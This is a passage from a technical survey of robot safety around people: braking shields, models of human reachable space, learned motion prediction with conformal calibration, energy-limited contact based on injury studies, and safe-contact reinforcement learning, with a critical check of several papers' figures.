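The proof holds for any policy, even an untrained one, as long as the arm follows its planned trajectory. Thumm and Althoff assume exact tracking, while the later framework by Thumm and colleagues allows for bounded tracking error by enlarging the robot's capsules.

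### How much room stopping takes

The size of the person's reachable space depends mostly on how long the robot takes to stop. In the published settings, a joint may turn at up to 2 rad/s, and braking may use a deceleration of $a = 10$ rad/s² with a jerk of $j = 400$ rad/s³. The time to stop from speed $v$ is

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v}{a} + \frac{a}{j} = \frac{2}{10} + \frac{10}{400} = 0.225 \text{ s}.$$

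The first term is the time needed if deceleration were at its maximum throughout. The second is the extra time needed because the deceleration has to build up and die away. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 m in 0.225 seconds.

The robot also travels while it brakes. Its average speed is half its initial speed, so the joint turns another $2 \times 0.225 / 2 = 0.225$ radians. A point 0.8 m from the joint moves about 0.18 m. If the hand and the arm are heading straight for each other, they need a gap of 0.63 m when braking starts. The gap shrinks quickly at lower speeds:

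| Joint speed | Time to stop | Hand travels | Arm travels | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 0.225 s | 45 cm | 18 cm | 63 cm |
| 1 rad/s | 0.125 s | 25 cm | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.5 rad/s | 0.075 s | 15 cm | 1.5 cm | 16.5 cm |
| 0.25 rad/s | 0.050 s | 10 cm | 0.5 cm | 10.5 cm |

These figures are for one turning joint. If several joints turned in the same direction, the end of the arm would move faster and the gap would be larger.

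The 4-millisecond step before braking adds 0.8 cm to the gap for the hand and about 0.6 cm for the arm. If the shield checked only once per action, it would have to verify the whole 200 milliseconds in advance. The hand could cover 40 cm in that time and the arm 32 cm. This would raise the gap from about 64 cm to 135 cm, which is too much for most people to share a workbench with the robot.

The first row is probably a worst case that the arm in the experiment never reached. Its planner always plans a gentle stop at a target no more than 0.4 radians ahead, with a deceleration of at most 2 rad/s² and a jerk of at most 15 rad/s³. Stopping within that distance requires a speed of no more than about 1.1 rad/s, and hard braking from that speed takes around 0.14 seconds.

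In *SaRA* (2022), Schepp, Thumm and colleagues used a six-jointed industrial arm whose measured braking time averaged 0.187 seconds and reached 0.528 seconds. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s would travel 37 cm in the average time and 1.06 m in the longest. They recalculated the braking time from the arm's current speed and acceleration. Always using the maximum would have been simpler, but the robot would have had to allow for its longest braking time even when moving slowly.

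### Calculating where the person could be

SaRA is a software tool that calculates the person's reachable occupancy from the measured positions of their joints. It offers three models, based on limits to speed, acceleration and position.

The speed model needs the least information. If a joint was at $y$ when the sensors measured it, the measurement error is at most $\delta$, and the top speed is $v_{\max}$, then after time $t$ the joint must be inside a ball around $y$ with radius

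$$r_{\text{vel}}(t) = \delta + v_{\max}\, t .$$

To cover a forearm, SaRA calculates one ball for the elbow and one for the wrist, encloses both in one shape, and adds the thickness of the arm. Schepp and colleagues use a body radius of 10 cm for the arms and 30 cm for the head and torso. A ball with a radius of 20.5 cm around the wrist covers the hand. It is large enough to contain an adult's outstretched fingers in any direction, so most of it is empty at any given moment.

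The acceleration model also uses the joint's measured velocity $\dot y$. The ball's centre moves with the joint to $y + \dot y\, t$, and its radius is

$$r_{\text{acc}}(t) = \delta + \delta_v\, t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\max}\, t^2 ,$$

where $\delta_v$ is the largest error in the velocity. Schepp and colleagues set $\delta = 4$ mm, $\delta_v = 0.04$ m/s and, for the hand, $a_{\max} = 50$ m/s². For a hand at rest, the results before adding the size of the hand are:

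| Time ahead | Speed model | Acceleration model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 s | 10.4 cm | 6.9 cm |
| 0.225 s | 45.4 cm | 127.9 cm |

For a hand at rest, the acceleration model is tighter than the speed model for about the first 80 milliseconds, because the hand needs time to speed up. After that, it allows speeds above 2 m/s and becomes far too loose. The acceleration model helps for longer when the hand is already moving away. If the hand retreats at 1 m/s, the acceleration model allows it to come only 1.9 cm closer within 50 milliseconds, while the speed model allows 10.4 cm.

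The position model is a ball around the shoulder whose radius starts at the length of the fully stretched arm and grows at the shoulder's top speed. This should help when the arm is already stretched out, provided the shoulder's top speed is lower than the hand's. Schepp and colleagues list 2 m/s for both the torso and the hand, so if the shoulder gets the torso's limit, the ball around the shoulder always contains the one around the hand. The position model's main advantage is then that it takes the least computation. If the robot is clear of this larger ball, there is no need to check the others.

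The person's body is always inside all three sets, so a movement is safe if the robot stays clear of at least one of them. In the slowest of four experiments, calculating the sets and testing them against the robot took 22 microseconds on average and 98 at most. Thumm and Althoff report an average of 0.5 milliseconds for a full verification step, an eighth of the time available. An occasional step could still take too long, but the shield can safely treat a late result as a failed test.

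### A more detailed model of the arm

SaRA's models treat the elbow and wrist as points that can move in any direction, although real joints can't. Pereira and Althoff (2018), in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, use joint angles instead. They recorded 38 people punching and swinging their arms as fast as they could, and took the limits on joint angles, speeds and accelerations from the recordings. The model also accounts for how the arm's pose and speed affect its possible acceleration. For instance, an arm near the end of its range can't accelerate equally well in both directions.

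Pereira and Althoff tested the model on separate motion-capture recordings, checking whether every correctly tracked marker on the arm stayed inside the predicted space. The markers stayed inside in all 96 everyday movements, which included construction work and stumbling, but went outside in some sports, dance and acrobatic movements. They argue that workshop safety rules usually forbid acrobatics, and that legislators and standards committees should decide which movements a model has to cover.

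The predictions covered at most the next 50 milliseconds. In the stopping example, that is long enough to stop a joint only if it turns at 0.25 rad/s or less, so the test provides little evidence about a fast arm that needs four times as long. According to the paper on this model, movements of the spine and shoulder also need further study.

Another drawback is computing time, which averaged less than 5 milliseconds in MATLAB, close to the shield's whole 4-millisecond cycle, and grows exponentially with the number of joints in the model. Pereira and Althoff's *A Cartesian-Space Method for Calculating Human Reachable Occupancy* therefore drops the joint angles and works directly with limits on position, speed and acceleration in space, as SaRA does. This rougher model probably suits the shield better, because the robot has to brake whenever the calculation finishes late.

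Whether people really stay below 2 m/s is a separate question from whether the calculation is correct.

### Colliding with a stopped robot

The shield guarantees only that the arm is at rest before contact, so collisions still happen. In one of Thumm and Althoff's simulated experiments, about 10% of episodes ended when the human figure walked into the stationary arm. They call these "safe collisions" and count them separately from collisions with a moving arm. The figure replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the robot, so a real person would probably have avoided many of these safe collisions.

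"Safe" here means the robot has complied with speed and separation monitoring, and all the energy in the collision comes from the person. Someone who turns quickly and hits their head on the robot's steel elbow can still get hurt, especially if the arm holds a sharp tool. Padding, rounded edges and a sensible mounting height are more useful against this than a better trajectory check.

Stopping is also sometimes the wrong response. If someone rests a hand on the stopped arm, the hand's capsule overlaps the robot's, so every new movement fails the test at its first moment, even one that would withdraw the arm. The robot has to wait until the person moves the hand away. The distance-based controllers in the previous section would instead try to back away, which is better if there is room behind the robot and worse if another person is there.

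The same strictness makes handovers difficult. Even a robot that could stop instantly would have to stay outside the 20.5 cm ball around the wrist while moving. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated collaboration tasks with the shield built in, uses the stopping mode by default, but for handovers it uses a mode that slows the robot to 5 mm/s before any contact.

### The risk of freezing

If the shield has to allow for every reach a person could make, a robot near a busy person may hardly move. The shield's developers acknowledge this problem. Beckert and colleagues write that allowing for human unpredictability may limit a robot's efficiency, and Pereira and Althoff write that the large set of possible movements may impede robots unnecessarily.

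The robot uses two plans. The long-term plan assumes that the person will do something likely, such as continuing with the current task. The robot commits only to the first small part of this plan, followed by a failsafe trajectory that would bring it to a stop and that allows for unlikely movements by the person. Because the robot keeps replanning, it should rarely have to complete the stop. In the reinforcement-learning version, the policy supplies the long-term plan.

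Frequent checks greatly reduce the extra distance a robot needs because it commits to long movements. In the stopping example, they cut the required gap from 135 cm to about 64 cm. Braking accounts for 63 cm of what remains, and more checking cannot reduce that, so a robot with slow brakes will always need a lot of room at high speed.

Although the robot needs more room at high speed, it can still move when people are close. If the nearest human capsule stays 40 cm away, the robot in the example can move straight towards it at about 1.3 rad/s. At 20 cm, it can move at about 0.6 rad/s. The shield should therefore mostly slow the robot near people rather than stop it, which fits the finding that such methods can keep a robot running with someone about 0.2 m away.

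Thumm and Althoff's results also suggest that overcautious stopping wasn't the main reason the robot missed its goals. With goals at random positions, about 25% of the shielded robot's episodes ran out of time. They found that the person was blocking the path to the goal in most of the unsuccessful episodes. The robot without a shield reached its goals about as often. However, this was one recorded task, in which someone walks up to a table and uses a wrench. A person whose hands constantly cross the robot's path would be a much harder test.

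Shrinking the human capsules isn't an attractive solution. When Pereira and Althoff halved the speed and acceleration ranges in their model, some everyday movements went outside the predicted space, so at least some of its size was necessary.

There are two better ways to give the robot more room to move. One is to let it keep moving at contact if its energy is low enough, as in the framework by Thumm and colleagues. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used that framework's energy limits to assess a learned manufacturing robot. The other is to predict the person's movement more closely and accept a small, measured chance of being wrong.

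### Statistical limits on human movement

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shield but replaces the worst-case speed model with a neural network that tracks the person through cameras. The network uses the person's last two seconds of movement to predict where 13 joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, and it estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

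A network can misjudge its own uncertainty, so they correct it with conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on held-out data to turn predictions into regions with a chosen success rate. For each held-out example, they divide the actual error by the uncertainty the network predicted. They then find the ratio $\alpha$ that covers 99.99% of the examples. The radius around a new prediction is

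$$r = \alpha \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)},$$

where the square root is the predicted standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. If $\alpha$ were 6 and the standard deviation 1.5 cm, the radius would be 9 cm. The speed model would need about 45 cm to cover the same hand over a 0.225-second stop. The network predicts only one pose per camera frame, so between frames the balls still expand at 2 m/s.

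The predicted sets had a median volume of 0.090 m³, compared with 0.686 m³ for the speed model, which makes them 7.6 times smaller, or roughly half as wide. However, a permitted movement can now end outside the predicted set. Individual joint positions did so about 1.6 times in 10,000, slightly more often than the intended 1 in 10,000.

A missed joint causes an accident only if the robot is where it can hit the person. To estimate how often this would happen, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random placements around a robot. Four placements produced a contact that the shield had classified as safe. From this, they calculate with 99.999% confidence that dangerous failures occur at most $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ times per hour. The system therefore narrowly meets performance level d, which requires fewer than $10^{-6}$ per hour.

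The bound depends heavily on the test conditions. The simulated person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone in its path for 23 minutes per hour would face roughly ten times the risk, well above the limit. All the test movements came from one person, and the evaluation excluded any faster than 2 m/s. Thumm and colleagues also note that an acceptable failure rate is necessary but not sufficient for certification, because their system has no backup hardware.

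A stricter calibration, which requires the sets to contain all the joints at once throughout a prediction, looks more promising. The median volume was then 0.413 m³, still 40% below the speed model's. The bound on dangerous failures fell to $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, lower than the speed model's $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which reflects errors in the cameras' pose estimates. However, the largest 5% of the sets exceeded 6.35 m³, about twice the corresponding volume for the speed model. The robot would have more room most of the time but less when the network is unsure, which is when caution is most useful.

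The statistical guarantee assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, and unfamiliar camera images can violate this assumption. When a detector flags an image as unusual, the system instead uses the pose it had predicted earlier. This reduced interruptions, but the guarantee doesn't strictly cover reused predictions.

The whole pipeline takes about 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm. In trials with a real arm and a depth camera, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. Thumm and colleagues leave it to future work to guarantee computing times and to handle people entering or leaving the workspace.

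### Shields around vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It may have learned a lot about kitchens but very little about stopping distances, so it seems natural to add a shield.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a filter to an existing model without retraining it. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, another encloses the hazard, and a control barrier function changes any command that would bring them too close. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from about 66% to 27% and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29% to 50%. The hazards were objects that the arm had to avoid knocking over, not people. The filter follows the hazard as it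 moves, whereas a reachability shield would cover everywhere the hazard could be by the time the arm had stopped.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also treats the model as a black box. It encloses the gripper and each rigid object in an ellipsoid, looks for the smallest change to the command that keeps them apart, and triggers an emergency stop if there isn't one. Near a person, this order would be risky because there may not be enough time to stop once no safe action remains. The reachability shield therefore checks the stopping motion before it permits the movement.

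*ShieldVLA* (2026) works during fine-tuning instead. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, to train a critic that estimates the states from which the robot can remain safe. The policy learns to maximise reward inside this safe region, and training switches to recovery near the region's edge. Unlike a Lagrangian method, this avoids trading safety against reward everywhere. But the region's boundary is a learned estimate, so the method doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that Thumm and Althoff's shield does.

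In principle, their shield could work with these models too, because it needs only a target for the arm, however the policy chose it. Many vision-language-action models output changes in the gripper's position instead of joint angles, and Thumm and Althoff write that their shield is equally compatible with such actions. The timing also fits, since Agarwal reduced each call to the model to about 177 milliseconds, slightly less than the 200 milliseconds between actions in the original shield. It would be harder to measure the person's pose reliably where people want to use such robots, such as in a cluttered kitchen where a counter hides half the body.

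## Allowing contact but limiting its energy

A robot cannot help a patient into a sleeve without touching the patient's arm, so a rule against all contact forbids the task. It also forbids washing someone, massaging a back or taking a small screw out of an open palm. The braking shield would stop the robot before it could start any of these tasks.

In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) consider unintended contact inevitable in cramped surroundings and for future humanoid robots. A robot that moves too gently to hurt anyone can also keep working when people come close. The fourth approach therefore permits contact but limits how much energy the robot can bring to it.

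### Two phases and two types of contact

A collision begins with a transient phase, which covers the first half-second and includes the initial blow. If contact lasts longer, the collision enters a quasi-static phase of more or less steady pressure. Regardless of phase, contact is either constrained, meaning the robot clamps a body part against something such as a table, or unconstrained, meaning the body part is free to move away.

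These distinctions are easy to confuse because the standards partly merge them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 uses "quasi-static" for clamping and "transient" for an impact from which the body part can recoil, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates phase from type, which is clearer because a hand caught between a robot and a table is first struck and then squeezed.

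The robot mostly has to be slow enough before it touches anyone, because the force of a collision is hard to reduce once contact begins. Some robots stop when they detect a collision, but Thumm and colleagues point out that these robots react too slowly to reduce the first peak in force by much. Padding helps a little. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applied limits of 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N afterwards, and found that a soft skin raised the safe speed by only about 0.05 to 0.1 m/s.

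The limit could apply to force, pressure, speed or energy. Force and pressure depend on the stiffness of the flesh and the area of contact, which the robot doesn't know in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the equations of motion also change abruptly at contact, so a safety proof for free motion often stops being valid there. A robot can, however, calculate its kinetic energy before contact from its own joint speeds. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) also describes energy limits as generally less conservative than limits on force or speed.

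### Energy and effective mass

The kinetic energy of a moving mass is

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, v^2 .$$

A mass of 5 kg carries 0.16 J at 0.25 m/s and 0.63 J at 0.5 m/s, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

For a robot arm, $m$ is the effective mass: the mass of a free block that would strike equally hard at the same point and in the same direction. It differs from the arm's weight because most of the arm moves more slowly than the point of contact. Kirschner and colleagues used a pendulum to imitate a robot, which makes the calculation simple:

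$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J + m\,l^2}{l_{\text{col}}^2} .$$

$J$ is the pendulum's moment of inertia about its centre of gravity, $l$ is the distance from the pivot to that centre, and $l_{\text{col}}$ is the distance from the pivot to the point of impact. One of the pendulums had a mass of 4.26 kg, with $J = 0.531$ kg m², $l = 0.782$ m and $l_{\text{col}} = 0.990$ m, so in a collision it was equivalent to a freely moving block of 3.20 kg.

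The effective mass of an arm changes with its pose and the direction of the impact. Kirschner and colleagues give 3 to 6 kg as typical for a lightweight arm. In an earlier study, they found a pose in which an arm holding a screwdriver had an effective mass of only 1.50 kg in the direction of movement. The ISO standard suggests using half the robot's total mass, a simple estimate that Thumm and colleagues note is incorrect.

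The person's mass matters too. When a robot hits a hand that can move away, some of the energy goes into pushing the hand. If the collision doesn't bounce, the energy left to deform the two bodies is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_h m_r}{m_h + m_r}\,v^2 ,$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose a 5 kg robot moves at 0.5 m/s. Against a free hand and forearm of 2.6 kg, $E$ is 0.21 J. If a table holds the hand in place, it behaves as if $m_h$ were infinite, and the full 0.63 J goes into deformation. This is the basic mechanical reason why clamping is worse, even before any squeezing begins.

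### What the injury studies measured

The standards' contact limits come mostly from pain studies in which volunteers had blunt objects pressed or knocked against them. Researchers can't ethically wound volunteers with sharp tools such as screwdrivers, so the evidence on sharp objects comes from dead animals.

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights onto pigs' dew claws (the small upper toes) as a substitute for human fingers on a hard surface. They used three aluminium shapes: a wedge, a thin sheet and an "edge" (the pointed corner of a tetrahedron). They recorded 351 impacts, with weights from 0.5 to 8 kg and speeds from 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. They concluded that avoiding open injuries seemed feasible below 0.5 m/s, and at up to 1.0 m/s for some masses.

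They then checked the results with a real arm, which pushed tools into claws tied to a wooden wall. The screwdriver, moving at 0.1 m/s, hit bone in 16 of 19 attempts and left 8 imprints but no open injuries. A breadboard (a thin plate for electronic components), moving at 0.2 m/s, left an imprint in all 13 contacts but also caused no open injuries. The impacts carried very little energy, about 0.008 J for the screwdriver and 0.04 J for the breadboard.

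Kirschner and colleagues tested unconstrained contact by swinging one pendulum into another, which carried the pig tissue and could swing away. The second pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kg, like a hand and forearm, or 6.4 kg, a little more than a whole arm. The 720 impacts, at nominal speeds of 0.25 to 2.0 m/s, caused 333 skin cuts and 19 deeper injuries to tendon or bone. At 0.5 m/s or less, the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts, and the edge cut the skin only with the 6.4 kg pendulum, in 16.7% of impacts.

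Those impacts were all perpendicular, but many accidental ones are glancing. The 2026 study added 1,080 impacts at angles of 45° and 70°, of which 107 (about 10%) cut the skin, compared with nearly half of the perpendicular impacts. The angled tests were all at 1.0 m/s or faster, which makes their lower rate of cuts more striking, but they also included lighter robot masses, which may partly explain it. Treating every free impact as perpendicular therefore seems a reasonable worst case.

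In the same study, Kirschner and colleagues convert the earlier results into energy thresholds. For each type of injury, they collect the energies of the impacts that caused it and set the threshold at the 5th percentile, so about one in twenty of the observed injuries happened below it. The threshold also depends on which energies the experimenters chose to test. Adding more high-energy impacts raises it, even though people's tolerance for injury hasn't changed.

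Pig tissue is also an uncertain guide to injuries in human hands. Pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand, and heat treatment during slaughter toughens it. Kirschner and colleagues also tested chicken drumsticks, which have thinner skin. The edge cut chicken skin at an average of 78 N and pig skin at 496 N. Pig claws look like a better guide to bone injuries, which occurred at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N, similar to most results for fingers from human cadavers. But tests on dead tissue can't measure bruising or pain. Kirschner and colleagues call for tests on human tissue and for data that account for age. This matters a great deal for care robots, whose users often have fragile skin.

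### Where the factor of 20 comes from

Thumm and colleagues build their safety framework, SARA shield, on these studies. They write in one place that unconstrained contact allows *forces* up to 20 times higher than constrained contact, and in another that critical skin injuries occur only at impact *speeds* 5 to 20 times higher.

The pendulum study, which they cite for both claims, reports neither figure. Kirschner and colleagues set the mass and speed of each impact and found that the values causing injury were "more than double" those in the drop tests. They also recorded forces, but advise against comparing them between the two studies. The drop-test sensor took 10,000 readings per second, while the pendulum's took 300 and had a range of only 500 N, so it could easily miss a short peak or cut it off. Taken at face value, the forces would still contradict the claim, because the edge cut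 skin at an average of 496 N in constrained contact and 448 N in unconstrained contact.

A 20-fold difference in speed couldn't have shown up in these experiments, because the slowest drop was at 0.2 m/s and the fastest pendulum impact at about 2.0 m/s. The number fits energy better. These are the limits that SARA shield uses, in joules, with the clamped value first and the free value second:

| Body part | Blunt | Wedge | Edge | Sheet |
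|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.05 / 2.0 | 0.02 / 0.375 | 0.11 / 0.9 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 / 1.3 | 0.05 / 2.0 | 0.02 / 0.375 | 0.11 / 0.9 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.05 / 0.5 | 0.02 / 0.2 | 0.11 / 0.5 |
| Chest | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.05 / 0.5 | 0.02 / 0.2 | 0.11 / 0.5 |
| Face | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.11 |

For a hand hit by the edge, the energy limit is 19 times as high when the hand is free as when it is clamped. At the same effective mass, this permits a speed 4.3 times as high, not 20 times. The paper's claim that a free hand can take a harder blow holds up, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than the paper suggests.

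A wedge may hit a free hand with 2.0 J, four times as much as a blunt surface, because the two limits are based on different harms. The blunt limit comes from the standard and concerns pain, while the wedge limit comes from visible damage to pig tissue, so an impact that meets the wedge limit could still hurt a lot. For a free face, sharp shapes are given the blunt limit, which is a poor guide to the injury a screwdriver might cause to an eye.

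### SARA shield's safety condition

SARA shield keeps the structure of the braking shield but changes what counts as passing the check. For each robot link, body part and short time interval, the condition is

$$\text{no contact} \;\lor\; \big(\text{free} \land T < T_{\text{free}}\big) \;\lor\; \big(\lnot\,\text{free} \land T < T_{\text{clamp}}\big).$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not", and $T$ is the link's kinetic energy. An interval passes if the link can't touch the body part, if any contact would be unconstrained and the energy is below the free limit, or if clamping is possible and the energy is below the stricter limit. If any interval fails, the whole motion is rejected.

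The arm can still move fast when someone is near if braking would bring its energy under the limit before the earliest possible contact. The robot in the experiments had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg at the point of impact. With an edge-shaped tool, the energy limits for a hand correspond to speeds of roughly 0.42 m/s in open space and 0.10 m/s where clamping is possible. The braking shield would require the arm to be at rest in both cases.

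### Ruling out clamping

The system must show that clamping is impossible before it may use the free limit. A person can be clamped between the robot and its surroundings, or between two links of the robot. The simplest way to rule out the first case is to show that the person's reachable occupancy doesn't touch the table or wall. But someone working at a table touches it most of the time, so with this test alone the system would nearly always have to use the strict limit. Thumm and colleagues add three ways to rule out clamping.

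One way to rule out clamping uses distance. If the gap between the robot link and the table is wider than the body part, the link can't pin it. The system takes the width from the 95th percentile of body measurements and assumes that someone tells it about an unusually large user. Several body parts can also fill a gap together, such as one hand on top of the other, so the system groups body parts that might touch, adds up their widths and applies the lowest clamping limit in the group. It leaves out harmless combinations, such as a hand and the forearm attached to it.

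Another uses the direction of motion, since a link that moves away from a table can't press a hand against it. Checking only the link's nearest point isn't enough, because a turning link can lift one end while the other comes down. Thumm and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on how fast *every* point of the link's capsule moves away from a surface:

$$\check v = n^{\top}\dot p_1 - (r + \ell)\,\lVert n \times \omega \rVert .$$

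Here $n$ is the direction straight out of the surface, $\dot p_1$ is the velocity of one end of the capsule's axis, $r$ and $\ell$ are the capsule's radius and axis length, and $\omega$ is the link's angular velocity. Suppose $r$ is 0.06 m, $\ell$ is 0.40 m, and the end of the axis rises from the table at 0.3 m/s. If the link turns at 0.5 rad/s about a horizontal axis, the bound is $0.3 - 0.46 \times 0.5 = 0.07$ m/s, so no part of the capsule is moving down. At 0.8 rad/s, the bound is −0.07 m/s, and the system must assume that clamping is possible. The full bound also subtracts allowances for measurement errors and for changes in speed during the interval. For clamping between two links, the system applies the same idea to their relative motion.

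The last way uses the robot's design. Manufacturers shape many collaborative arms, or limit their joints, so that certain pairs of links can't trap anything between them, and an engineer can list these pairs in advance.

All of this relies on a map of every large, fixed object that a person could be pinned against. Such a map is realistic for a factory cell, but in a hospital room someone will eventually bring in a trolley that isn't on the map. The robot could then treat a dangerous contact that pins a person against the trolley as a free one.

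### Bounding the energy of each link

For link $i$, Thumm and colleagues calculate

$$T_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^{\top} E_i\, B(q)\, E_i\, \dot q ,$$

where $\dot q$ contains the joint speeds and $B(q)$ is the inertia matrix, which describes how the arm's mass resists motion in its current pose. $E_i$ keeps the speeds of the joints up to link $i$ and sets the rest to zero. A point on the forearm doesn't move when the wrist turns, so the wrist's speed doesn't count towards a blow from the forearm.

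The formula doesn't need the direction of contact, which is unknown beforehand. An earlier method by Haddadin and colleagues calculates the mass reflected in the direction of contact, so it has to assume that direction. SARA shield counts all the energy that could matter in any direction. It checks the energy only at the start and end of each interval, so it could miss a higher value in between, although little can change in a few milliseconds.

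Kinetic energy does not measure how hard a slow robot can push, however. An arm moving at 1 mm/s has almost no kinetic energy, but if its controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and its target position is 10 cm inside someone's ribs, it will end up pressing with 200 N. That is well above the 140 N limit for sustained contact used in the soft-skin tests. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control* points out that a person clamped against a wall may be unable to escape even after the robot has stopped, and discusses controllers that lower their stiffness to limit energy and power.

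SARA shield relies on a separate reaction to handle sustained pressure. In the experiments, a force sensor triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds. This arrangement suits accidental collisions, but in dressing or massage, where the robot presses on someone for minutes, safety would depend mostly on the separate reaction.

### How much faster the robot worked

To measure efficiency, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people each doing five three-minute tasks beside a stopped robot: two kinds of block stacking, a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot modules. For each of the 30 recordings, they simulated an arm moving back and forth between two places on the table while the recorded person worked. Efficiency is the distance the arm covered along its path, as a percentage of what it would cover with no safety system.

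| Safety rule | Blunt tool | Sharp tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Brake before any possible contact | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Reflected mass, clamping limits throughout | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| SARA shield, clamping limits throughout | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

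The biggest gain over braking, 23 percentage points, comes from permitting low-energy contact at all. Telling free contact from clamping adds another 10.

That last gain makes sense for sharp tools, whose limits differ a lot between the two types of contact. It is puzzling for the blunt tool, because the published blunt limits are the same for both types, so telling them apart shouldn't make any difference. Either the simulation used other limits or the two versions differed in another way that the paper doesn't describe.

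Thumm and colleagues report p-values of around $10^{-11}$ for SARA shield's advantage over each alternative. These match a test on 60 pairs, with each recording counted twice, once for each type of tool, even though the two results are identical for most of the alternatives. The recordings also came from only six people, and if each person counts once, the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. The advantage was very consistent, so it is probably real, but data from six people can't support that much certainty.

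A test on the real arm gave similar results. With an edge-shaped tool and a user doing the same tasks, SARA shield reached 93.7% efficiency and the braking shield 55.9%. With SARA shield, the arm hardly slowed as it crossed open space, and near the table it continued at a safe speed where the braking shield made it wait.

### Whether the energy stayed within the limits

For constrained contact, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a commercial force-measuring device with adjustable stiffness. They converted each energy limit to a force using the standard's formula,

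$$F = \sqrt{2KT},$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the body part. With $K = 75{,}000$ N/m, for example, 0.49 J corresponds to 271 N and 0.02 J to 55 N. They made five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the arm slows down as intended. They entered the person's pose by hand, though, so the test didn't cover errors in tracking, and a force sensor can't tell whether a pointed tool would have broken the skin.

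Thumm and colleagues tested unconstrained contact by having the arm hit a pendulum, and used the height of the swing to calculate the energy it had received. They set limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J and varied the pendulum's mass from about 1.1 to 6.1 kg. The pendulum's energy stayed below the limit every time.

The pendulum test is weaker evidence than it looks. Thumm and colleagues argue from conservation of energy that the robot can't have had more energy than the pendulum received, but conservation only means that the pendulum can't receive more than the robot had. If two equal masses collide without bouncing, the one that was at rest receives only a quarter of the original energy as motion, so a robot with nearly four times the permitted energy could have passed. Thumm and colleagues report that the swings were well below the limit at higher speeds, and suggest that the collisions weren't perfectly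 elastic. In a collision with a person, part of the missing energy would go into deforming the flesh. Measuring the arm's speed just before impact would have been a better test.

### Learning to touch gently

Safe contact can also be a training goal. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm in simulation to pick small objects out of a person's palm. The policy observes the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and moves the gripper a short distance at each step.

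The reward includes a bonus of 500 for reaching the object and a term for the contact force $F_N$, with a threshold of 50 N. The paper prints one formula for forces below the threshold and another for forces above it, but both simplify to

$$r_s = 50 - F_N .$$

Each extra newton lowers the reward by the same amount below and above the 50 N threshold. In the final version, this term has a weight of 2. Leaving out the smaller terms, a gentle contact at 10 N earns $500 + 2 \times 40 = 580$ points. A contact at 100 N, twice the threshold, still earns 400 points, which is more than the robot gets for not touching the hand at all, and this is the usual weakness of a finite penalty.

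With a reward only for reaching, 52% of simulated episodes exceeded 50 N. Adding the force term reduced this violation rate to 13%, and ContactRL's final reward, which also discourages jerky movement and encourages smaller steps near the hand, reduced it to 0.2%. With the final reward, the robot succeeded in 87.17% of episodes. A Lagrangian method also had a violation rate of 0.2% but succeeded in only 55.6% of episodes, while constrained policy optimisation succeeded in 33.3% with a violation rate of 2.4%. ContactRL therefore finished the task more often and moved more smoothly than the Lagrangian method, but was no safer.

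Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can't guarantee safety alone, so on the real robot they add a shield that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 J. They use a mass of 0.93 kg, which gives a top speed of

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 0.30 / 0.93} \approx 0.80 \text{ m/s}.$$

But 0.93 kg is about the mass of the gripper alone, and the arm behind it adds to the energy of the impact. With an effective mass of 3 kg, the low end of the typical range for a lightweight arm, the energy at that speed would be 0.97 J, about twice the standard's limit for blunt contact with a hand.

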